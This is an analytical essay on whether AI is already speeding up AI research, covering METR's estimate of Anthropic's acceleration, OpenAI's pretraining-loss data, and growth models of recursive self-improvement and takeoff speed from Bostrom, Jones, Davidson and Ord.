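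In a report published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. Anthropic was less certain in the confidential version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By November Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thinks it has already met.

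### Three meanings of "twice as fast"

A claim that AI has doubled the speed of research can refer to how productive researchers feel, how much research labour gets done or how quickly the models improve. Researchers can report directly how productive they feel. For research labour, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold uplift as one where the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and instead having employees who did four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The speedup in model improvement is a rate, such as points gained per year on a capability index, divided by the same rate in an earlier period.

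A doubling of the first can have very little effect on the last. Suppose researchers feel twice as productive because AI has halved the time they spend programming, which used to fill half of a 40-hour week. The same work now takes 30 hours, so research labour has risen by a factor of 40 ÷ 30, or 1.33. But better software also requires computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally (economists call this a Cobb-Douglas model), and computing power is unchanged, then

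software speed-up = √(labour uplift) = √1.33 ≈ 1.15

Software is also only one source of growth in effective compute. If better software and additional computing power normally contribute half each, then

capability speed-up = ½ + ½ × 1.15 ≈ 1.08

The researchers feel they are working twice as fast, but the models are improving only 8% faster. If research labour really had doubled, the models would be improving 21% faster. Doubling the pace of improvement would take nine times the labour.

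The labour uplift is hard to measure. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR had expected reported speed to rise more than value. Randomised trials avoid self-reports, and an early METR trial found that AI *slowed* experienced open-source developers by 20% in the first half of 2025. The follow-up was less informative, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Many developers would not work without AI, which made it harder to find a comparison group as AI improved, and METR could not reliably time those who ran several AI agents at once.

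The amount of code merged is also an imperfect measure of productivity. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. METR's Thomas Kwa argued in July that the increase still implies a researcher uplift above 2, provided that each line is as good and as concise as before, though he notes that others at METR disagree (Kwa 2026).

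### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic's data. They held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark results, training compute, headcount and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work but did not pay METR.

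The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the index grew before and after October 2025. It included models that Anthropic never released, dating each by when most employees could use it.

| Quantity | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth of AECI since October 2025, relative to before | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
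| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Same comparison with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of the pace on well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa notes, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. The wider range comes largely from the scale of the index, which has no natural unit. Whoever builds it must assume how task difficulty is distributed, and some assumptions stretch the top of the scale, so steady progress looks like acceleration. Most of the alternatives METR tried fitted the data about equally well.

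The estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, and METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration is an artefact. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case 1.9 may be closer to Anthropic's true figure.

Adding the unreleased internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user replotted METR's graph and found that a mixture also fits well, with the index jumping at Mythos and then rising 1.63 times as steeply as before.

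The 80% figure is a subjective guess about causes. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's employees had no consensus. One said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more ideas, while another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Multiplying the measured excess of 0.9 by 80% gives 0.72, or a speed-up of about 1.7 due to AI, which Lifland and colleagues used in their November forecasts.

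Readers cannot check this attribution, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions cover key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

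### Pretraining loss and discoveries

Later in November, OpenAI published data of another kind. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before reinforcement learning teaches it to reason and carry out tasks. Researchers measure how well it has learned by its average loss on text it has not seen:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token (piece of text) that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens. A lower L, also called log-perplexity, means better predictions. OpenAI released the figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on the same sample of its own code. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted developers to have a common measure for safety standards, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

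In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls more in nine months than it did in the four years from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown.

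If loss falls seven times faster, ability does not necessarily grow seven times faster. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not capture, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out.

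Capability indices show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. On 5 December three METR researchers suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so when models can write at length, their results may not improve as much as their predictions do. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis from a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

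Another approach is to count the discoveries AI has helped people make. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Cunningham and a colleague, Nate Rush, gathered every public series of discoveries they could and looked for changes in slope. Reports of security vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply. Mathematical results, which are harder to count, had accelerated somewhat. Optimisations, such as faster algorithms, showed no dramatic acceleration.

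Optimisation is the closest of these fields to AI research, so its result is evidence against a large speed-up by that summer. The evidence is fairly weak, because AI companies have good reason to keep such discoveries secret. It is also old by the standards of 2026. Pachocki now thinks that as early as 2027 AI could produce a burst of advances in the algorithms used to train models, as it already has in mathematics.

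These measurements all indicate that something has sped up, but they do not confirm one another's numbers. The Anthropic index covers one company's finished models and changes slope in October 2025, while the loss data cover another company's unfinished models and change slope four months later. The discovery counts depend partly on how many people use AI to search, so they could rise even if the models stayed the same.

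### From a doubling to superintelligence within a year

Cotra draws the most dramatic conclusion from the assessment, arguing that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra first runs the calculation above in reverse. If capabilities are improving twice as fast because of better software, the software must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, since the growth of computing power has not changed. She uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, and squares it to get a labour uplift of 4 to 9. She then adjusts for faster research using up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more labour just to keep progress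 at double speed. After several months, she thinks, the uplift may have reached 10.

The remaining element is feedback, in which better models raise the uplift and so produce still better models sooner. A simple calculation, which is not Cotra's own, shows how this could fit into a year. Anthropic made about two years of progress, at its old pace, in the year to October 2026. The table treats that amount of progress as one step and shows how long further steps would take if the pace changed by a fixed proportion with each one.

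| Change in pace with each step | Next step | Next three steps | All further steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 6 months | 10.5 months | 12 months |
| Rises by half | 8 months | 17 months | 24 months |
| Rises by a fifth | 10 months | 25 months | 5 years |
| Stays at double the old pace | 12 months | 3 years | No limit |
| Returns at once to the old pace | 24 months | 6 years | No limit |

If the pace doubles with each step, superintelligence arrives within the year, however many steps away it is, unless progress reaches a limit first. At a constant pace, the arrival date depends heavily on the number of steps, which nobody knows.

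Cotra's conclusion therefore depends on a rate of compounding that the public data don't contain. METR observed one change of pace, which is as compatible with a single, lasting increase in speed as with compounding. A second doubling would be evidence of compounding. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This supports Cotra's conclusion, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Whether the feedback could sustain itself depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

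The tenfold uplift is also uncertain because it depends heavily on the overall speed-up. We again assume that AI causes 80% of the acceleration and that software and computing power normally contribute equally. An overall speed-up of 1.3, which would not have surprised METR, then requires a labour uplift of only 2.2, and a speed-up of 3 requires nearly 18.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff report an uplift of about 12, surprisingly close to her own figure. Those reports come from informal Slack polls, in which employees voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made them, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. If speed overstates value at Anthropic as much as it did in METR's survey, the uplift in value would be between 5.6 and 8. That is still very large, and within Cotra's original range of 4 to 9. Her case that AI already contributes a great deal of research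 labour is stronger than her case for what happens next.

### One-off gains and other causes

Anthropic may simply have gone through the same change as OpenAI, a year later. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's progress showed no such change then, but roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. Each company accelerated once, and the frontier as a whole is not moving at four times its original pace. Nobody attributed OpenAI's 2024 acceleration to AI agents, because agents were not good enough yet.

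This is a serious alternative explanation for the start of the acceleration, which METR also suspects had causes other than AI. It explains less convincingly why progress was still fast a year later, which is what the 80% refers to. However, METR's reasons for that judgement are redacted, so nostalgebraist's readers can't weigh them.

The fall in OpenAI's loss also has a plausible one-off cause. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The loss could have fallen because OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied the ideas its human researchers had accumulated and then used computing power it already had. If so, the old slope is also misleading, because it includes the years when pretraining had stalled.

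Neither explanation accounts for the results at both companies. Reinforcement learning cannot explain the drop in OpenAI's loss, because OpenAI measures it before that stage, and a repair to OpenAI's pretraining cannot explain Anthropic's index. A sceptic needs two separate causes that happened to take effect within months of each other. That is plausible in an industry that changes its methods every year, but AI assistance would explain both results.

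The growth rate of a total can also rise when the growth rate of each part does not. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold since then. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, the combined growth rate moved towards Anthropic's, which would happen even if neither company grew faster than before.

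Benchmark tuning could also inflate the trend. If a company increasingly trains its models on the sort of problem its index contains, the index will rise faster than general ability. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models. The fourth, an index built from WeirdML, continued along a straight line. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, a setting that reinforcement learning had not focused on.

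All of this evidence is skewed towards tasks with clear answers. METR limited its main conclusion to well-specified tasks, which reveal little about an AI's research taste. According to Bot Mutiny, METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". So at the time of the assessment, AI was helping people do research much faster, but takeoff in the sense of human-level AI had not begun.

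### What to watch in 2027

The rows of the table above soon diverge. The recent trend on METR's graph is about 29 index points a year. At that pace, Anthropic's models would gain about 15 points between October 2026 and April 2027. They would gain about 29 if the pace doubles again and about 8 if it returns to its old level. Noisy scores could easily hide a 20% increase in the pace, but probably not a doubling. But the benchmarks behind the index are increasingly saturated, so the comparison needs harder tests that score early and late models on the same scale.

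A steady pace would also be informative. If Cotra is right that ideas get harder to find, AI's contribution would have to keep growing to hold progress at double speed for another year without faster growth in staff or computing power. The speedup from a one-off improvement in training methods should instead fade as researchers exhaust what it made possible. The evidence would be clearest at a company that stops hiring and adding chips, because continued acceleration there would have few other explanations.

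Another check is whether OpenAI's loss keeps falling at its present rate, which would lower it by about 0.08 over six months, compared with 0.01 at the old rate. If gw is right, the decline should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and spare computing power. If nostalgebraist is right, companies that have already adopted large-scale reinforcement learning should not show a second lasting increase in their capability scores. Such an increase at both OpenAI and Anthropic would be hard to explain without AI's help.

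The most direct sign would be AI systems, rather than people, choosing and running the experiments and finding improvements that researchers then use in the next flagship model. If the time between such improvements also shrank from one model to the next, the process would be sustaining itself. Outsiders might learn of this late, because METR's access ended on 29 October and a company could use the decisive models internally for months before anyone else can test them.

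## When does AI that improves AI keep speeding up?

Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year assumes that each improvement in AI makes the next one arrive sooner. A better AI system does more research, but the next improvement may also be harder to find, so progress speeds up only if the extra research outweighs the extra difficulty.

### Bostrom's equation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed this comparison as an equation:

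rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people and machines put into making a system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter by applying effort. *Superintelligence 6*, the reading-group post from 2014, reconstructs Bostrom's argument for a short takeoff in ten steps:

1. By definition, intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance.
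2. Recalcitrance probably falls or stays level when AI reaches human level.
3. Optimization power rises after that point, because success attracts interest and money.
4. The ratio of the two stays high for a while before the crossover, where the system starts to do most of the work of improving itself.
5. Either so high a ratio is enough for explosive growth, or the crossover is close.
6. Human-level AI therefore reaches the crossover within minutes to years.
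7. After the crossover, optimization power climbs ever faster, along with the system's own ability.
8. Recalcitrance doesn't grow much between the crossover and superintelligence.
9. A system at the crossover therefore becomes superintelligent within minutes to years.
10. Human-level AI therefore probably becomes superintelligent within minutes to years.

The post cites pages of the book for steps 2, 3 and 7 but not for 4, 5 and 8. Its writer warned that the argument relies on some assumptions the chapter never states. The writer did not think the argument held up and considered step 5 the most controversial. Hanson's doubt that one project could out-innovate the rest of the world applies to that step. The technology writer Kevin Kelly also objected to it, arguing that faster thinking would soon be held up by slower processes.

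Readers of the post also disputed step 2. Bostrom had suggested that a human-level system could easily improve by reading the whole internet or running on more hardware. One commenter asked why its developers wouldn't have used those methods before it reached human level. Another replied that a less intelligent system might be unable to read at all, but admitted that this left the sudden jump unexplained. Later developments support the first commenter, since language models learned from much of the public internet while they were still far below human level.

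Sebastian Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015) challenges step 8. It keeps Bostrom's equation but lets recalcitrance rise, which might happen because researchers find the easy improvements first. If optimization power increases in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also increases in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel, and intelligence eventually grows by the same amount every year.

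Benthall wrote that Bostrom had not mentioned this possibility, which is a little unfair. Bostrom expected steeply diminishing returns from better diets, for example, and eventually diminishing returns for brain emulations too. He found recalcitrance hard to judge for AI algorithms.

Benthall also gave a more specific argument about prediction, which he considered essential to intelligence. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or collecting better data. But accuracy can't get better than perfect, hardware limits speed, and a system has no rational way to improve the assumptions it holds before it has seen any data. It can get better data only by interacting with the world. This is a good argument against an intelligence explosion in a program that rewrites its own code in isolation. The argument is much weaker when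 a company gives its AI systems chips, data and experiments, and Benthall did not consider it decisive.

### The growth exponent

Bostrom's case and Benthall's both fit one equation:

dA/dt = k × A^q

Here A is AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, k is a constant and q is the growth exponent. When optimization power rises in proportion to A and recalcitrance is constant, q is 1. In Benthall's case, recalcitrance also rises in proportion to A, and q is 0. If recalcitrance instead halved every time A doubled, q would be 2.

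The effect of q is easiest to see in how long A takes to double. The proportional growth rate, (dA/dt) ÷ A, equals k × A^(q−1). Doubling A multiplies this rate by 2^(q−1), so each doubling takes 2^(1−q) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling always takes a year.

| q | First three doublings, in months | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
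| 0 | 12, 24, 48 | 1,023 years | Straight line |
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24 | 75 years | Quadratic |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6 | 3.3 years | Infinite after 3.4 years |
| 2 | 12, 6, 3 | Just under 2 years | Infinite after 2 years |

If q is above 1, the curve reaches infinity on a definite date, because doubling times that shrink by a constant proportion add up to a finite total. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Ord writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that he is not sure anyone in the field expects capability to actually become infinite. The equation can still be a good model of part of the curve, as an exponential is for the early growth of a population that later runs out of food.

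Human population followed this kind of curve for a long time. According to figures in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), the population was about 200 million at the start of the first century and took 1,100 years to double. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. On average, each doubling took a little under half as long as the one before, which is close to q = 2. More people could farm more land and came up with more ideas about how to farm it.

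### Jones's growth model, applied to software

To find q for AI, most researchers start from a model of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to software, its central equation is

dS/dt = a × L^λ × S^(1−β)

S is the level of software, L is the amount of research labour and a is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for parallel researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%. The exponent β, which is above zero, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same team's percentage rate of improvement falls by 29% each time S doubles.

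With a fixed number of human researchers, q is 1 − β, so progress slows. This is normal. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady growth has required more and more research effort, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

AI changes the calculation because better software supplies more labour. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, models a company where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to S. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which the model holds constant. Doubling labour alone therefore multiplies research input by only 2^α, where α is below 1. The labour term L^λ becomes S^(λα), and

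dS/dt ∝ S^(λα) × S^(1−β) = S^(1+λα−β)

This is the earlier growth equation with q = 1 + λα − β. The rule for doubling times follows directly:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(β−λα)

The extra labour shortens the next doubling by a factor of 2^(λα), while the scarcity of ideas lengthens it by a factor of 2^β. Davidson and Houlden define the returns parameter as the ratio of the two exponents:

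r = λα ÷ β

Software progress speeds up when r is above 1, because the extra labour has the larger effect, and slows down when r is below 1.

Suppose λα is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a month. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate for r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so the table compares 1.2 with values at and below the threshold.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.417 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
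| q | 1.083 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | About 6% shorter | The same | About 9% longer |
| First 10 doublings | 8 months | 10 months | 15 months |
| First 40 doublings (about a trillionfold) | 16 months | 40 months | 28.5 years |
| All doublings, counted from the first | 18 months | No limit | No limit |

The first ten doublings take only about seven months longer at r = 0.8 than at r = 1.2, but the first forty take 27 years longer. The exact value of r therefore matters most to people who think software can still improve a lot.

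### What r measures, and how it differs from q

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe r as the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles. They use an example to show why a feedback loop can exist without speeding up. A system has 200 units of input, produces 20 units of output and reinvests 2 of them, so its inputs grow by 1%. Once inputs have doubled to 400, growing by 1% takes 4 units. If output has also doubled, to 40, reinvesting a tenth of it provides those 4 units, and growth continues at 1%. If output has risen to 50, growth speeds up to 1.25%. If it has risen only to 30, growth slows to 0.75%, even though the system still reinvests a tenth of its output.

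The growth exponent q is the power in the growth equation, while r compares the size of two effects. One formula connects them:

q = 1 + β × (r − 1)

When r is 1, the second term is zero, so q is also 1 whatever the value of β. Away from this threshold, q and r can differ a lot. For example, with β = 0.1, an r of 3 gives a q of only 1.2.

Researchers prefer to estimate r because q depends on the units used to measure the level of technology, which has no natural units, as Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If we measured software by the square of S, each old doubling would count as two, and the exponents for extra labour and for harder ideas would both halve. In the first column of the table, q would fall from 1.083 to 1.042, but r would still be 1.2.

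Jones's equation also treats labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same computing power over more and more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1 for the acceleration to last. In the long run, the smaller one replaces r in the formula for q.

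In Tadepalli's model, AI never automates quite all of the research, yet progress can accelerate indefinitely if the share left to humans shrinks fast enough. Even full automation doesn't guarantee indefinite acceleration. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but Cunningham and colleagues reply that it may not if ideas get harder to find or another bottleneck slows the feedback loop.

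The strength of the loop can also change as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues measure it by the percentage increase in the rate of improvement when software gets 1% better, which is the value of q at that moment. This value can rise above 1 and then fall back, producing what they call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that process free, training would become only twice as efficient. Similarly, if a company's code runs its chips at half their maximum speed, AI can at most double that speed. By their rough calibration, the loop is currently below the threshold but getting stronger.

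Besides the software loop, AI could design better chips, and AI with robots could build more of them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue that the r values of separate loops add up, so a software loop of 0.7 and a chip-design loop of 0.5 would together reach 1.2, which is above the threshold. Higher economic output also pays for more research, which creates an economic loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns. But these equations leave out delays, such as the years it can take for an improvement in chip manufacturing to reach researchers.

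### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

With a constant q, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity by some date. Ord shows that other equations allow something in between. Let capability rise at a speed f(A), where f can be any function. The time needed for each small step upward is the size of the step divided by the speed at that height, so the time needed to climb from today's level, A₀, to infinity is

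t* = ∫ dA ÷ f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If this total is finite, there is a singularity. It is finite for A², and for A raised to any power above 1, but not for A × log A. With A × log A, the doublings take roughly 12 months, 6 months, 4 months, 3 months and so on, with the nth doubling taking 12/n months. Each doubling is faster than the last, but the total has no upper bound. Even so, a thousand doublings would take only about seven and a half years.

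Such an equation could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and they learned a little from one another, so that each one's contribution grew with the logarithm of their number. Kurzweil preferred this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord regards it as a narrow possibility if feedback is continuous, because it would be ruled out if there were slightly more duplication or if ideas were slightly harder to find. It becomes much more likely once the model includes the time each round of improvement takes.

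### Generation time

AI that helps to build better AI does so in rounds, and Ord calls the time for one round the generation time. A round can take months, because a company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help to build the next one. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also rises in steps, though it seems smooth. If they are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to travel between them.

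At any given date, an AI company has completed a finite number of rounds, and each has added a finite amount of capability. Capability can therefore become infinite only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. Ord's singularity theorem has two conditions:

- the generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total;
- the gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

A singularity requires the generation times to have a finite sum and the gains in A to have an infinite one. Exceeding one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for missing the other. Suppose the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. The gains are enormous, but the generation times have no finite sum, so there is no singularity. Now suppose the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is slightly less, and adds only 1/n to A. The generation times have a finite sum and the gains do not,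 so A reaches infinity in a finite time.

Doubling times are a poor guide here because they combine the length of a round with the size of the gain. Suppose every round takes a year, and capability rises twofold in the first, fourfold in the second and 16-fold in the third. The average doubling time falls from 12 months to 6 and then to 3. If the pattern continues, it approaches zero, but the company still completes only one round a year, and its capability never becomes infinite.

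### Solomonoff's example, with a floor

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of machine learning, proposed an explosion driven by shorter generation times in 1985. In Ord's simplified version, AI researchers take over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The researchers themselves then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and

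2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

After four years, computers are infinitely fast.

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) makes more gradual assumptions. It assumes that the cost of computing halves every four years at first, then every two years once AIs doing research match the human computer science community. In Solomonoff's main case, research capacity becomes infinite (the "infinity point") after about 11 years. At other levels of spending, this takes from under 5 to over 20 years. Solomonoff noted that infinities in science usually mean the equations no longer hold, and said only that a hundredfold growth in research capacity over the 11 years seemed very likely.

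If no round in Ord's version can take less than a month, the first five rounds still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth would otherwise take about three weeks, but it takes a month, as does every round after it.

| Time since the start | Speed with no floor | Speed with a one-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3 years 9 months | 16 times | 16 times |
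| 4 years | Infinite | 64 times |
| 5 years | – | About 260,000 times |
| 6 years | – | About a billion times |

The two curves are identical for almost four years. After that, the one with a floor is an ordinary exponential with a doubling time of one month. This is still growth of about 4,000-fold a year, so removing the singularity hardly makes the process manageable. (If each round added a fixed amount instead of doubling the speed, the curve would turn into a straight line.)

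Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time that each round of improvement can take. Replacing today's most advanced method of printing chips would take decades, improving pretraining takes months, and an AI system can rewrite the scaffolding (the software that turns a model into an agent) in seconds. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so they would probably run out of improvements unless the slower parts changed too. Ord expects growth to be exponential at first, while people do the research. It would then become faster than exponential as automation shortened each round, and settle into a much steeper exponential once the rounds could not get any shorter. Eventually it would level off.

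Retraining is the most obvious source of delay, since companies often train a new flagship model from scratch. Davidson (2025), a rough research note, argues that this would slow the acceleration but not prevent it. In its calculations, the explosion takes about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days and about twice as long if it lasts 30. Developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. Ord doesn't dispute that this would work for a while, but expects training times to stop falling eventually. Davidson's claim that progress would accelerate is compatible with Ord's claim that it wouldn't become infinite. They differ more on how long the acceleration would last, which depends on how short a useful training run can be.

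### One history, several shapes

All these equations assume that capability can be measured as a number. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked how much smarter a more powerful computer is. It may calculate twice as many square roots in the same time, which suggests that it is twice as smart. But it may predict the weather only a fixed number of days further ahead, which suggests that its intelligence has grown by a fixed amount.

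In chess, too, the shape of progress depends on the scale. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its progress is linear in Elo points but exponential in its odds of beating a fixed opponent. The same games therefore give a growth exponent of 0 on the first scale and 1 on the second. Bostrom never defined a unit of intelligence, so the exponential growth that Benthall attributed to him and the linear growth that Benthall proposed instead could describe the same machine.

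A singularity remains on a logarithmic scale, because when a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. But it disappears on a scale that has a maximum, such as a success rate. Consider an AI system that fails on average once in 10 hours of work, then once in 100 hours, then once in 1,000. Its success rate on one-hour tasks is about 90%, then 99%, then 99.9%. If the time between failures becomes infinite, the success rate reaches only 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the time between failures. An infinite horizon, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect AI to reach eventually, would mean perfect reliability on tasks like METR's, but not infinite intelligence. The system might still learn slowly or lack originality.

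The choice of scale also determines which abilities we are measuring. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help AI find better algorithms from the broad ones that the economy needs. The narrow abilities could accelerate alone for some time, and an index made up mostly of coding and mathematics would then show an explosion that few people outside the AI companies noticed.

Even on an agreed scale, measurements from a limited period can't determine what comes next. If capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, that could be the start of a curve with q above 1. But the growth rate could also keep rising by ten percentage points a month, in which case capability never becomes infinite. By 2000, the human population had doubled five times in a row, each time faster than the time before, and extending that trend would have predicted nearly 13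 billion people well before 2040. Population growth slowed instead, and there are a little over 8 billion people today.

Measurement error also makes it hard to tell whether progress will keep speeding up. If software now doubles every three months, the next three doublings would take about 2.8, 2.7 and 2.5 months at r = 1.2, and 3.3, 3.6 and 3.9 months at r = 0.8. METR's alternative estimates of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so the error in such estimates can easily exceed the difference between an explosion and a slowdown. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that existing estimates of returns rest on flawed data and models.

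Ord would count a measured q above 1 as only limited evidence for an explosion. He would also look at whether q is rising or falling, and at how quickly and how far generation times can shrink. Outsiders know little about how generation times can shrink, and Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

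## How long would takeoff last, and by what measure?

Even if we knew exactly how AI capability would grow, the length of takeoff would depend on which points we chose as its start and end. Bostrom measures from human-level AI to superintelligence. Others choose different milestones, or track the economy, technology or safety research instead of AI's abilities.

### Measures of takeoff speed

Davidson (2023) measures takeoff from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. Bostrom's measure starts at about the point where Davidson's ends, so the three years that Davidson forecast hardly overlap with the period Bostrom measures.

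The AI Futures Project measures takeoff from the Automated Coder to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Between the two is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This period starts before human level, because an Automated Coder may still lack research taste. It also ends earlier than Bostrom's, which runs until strong superintelligence, a level vastly above all of humanity combined. An ASI leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

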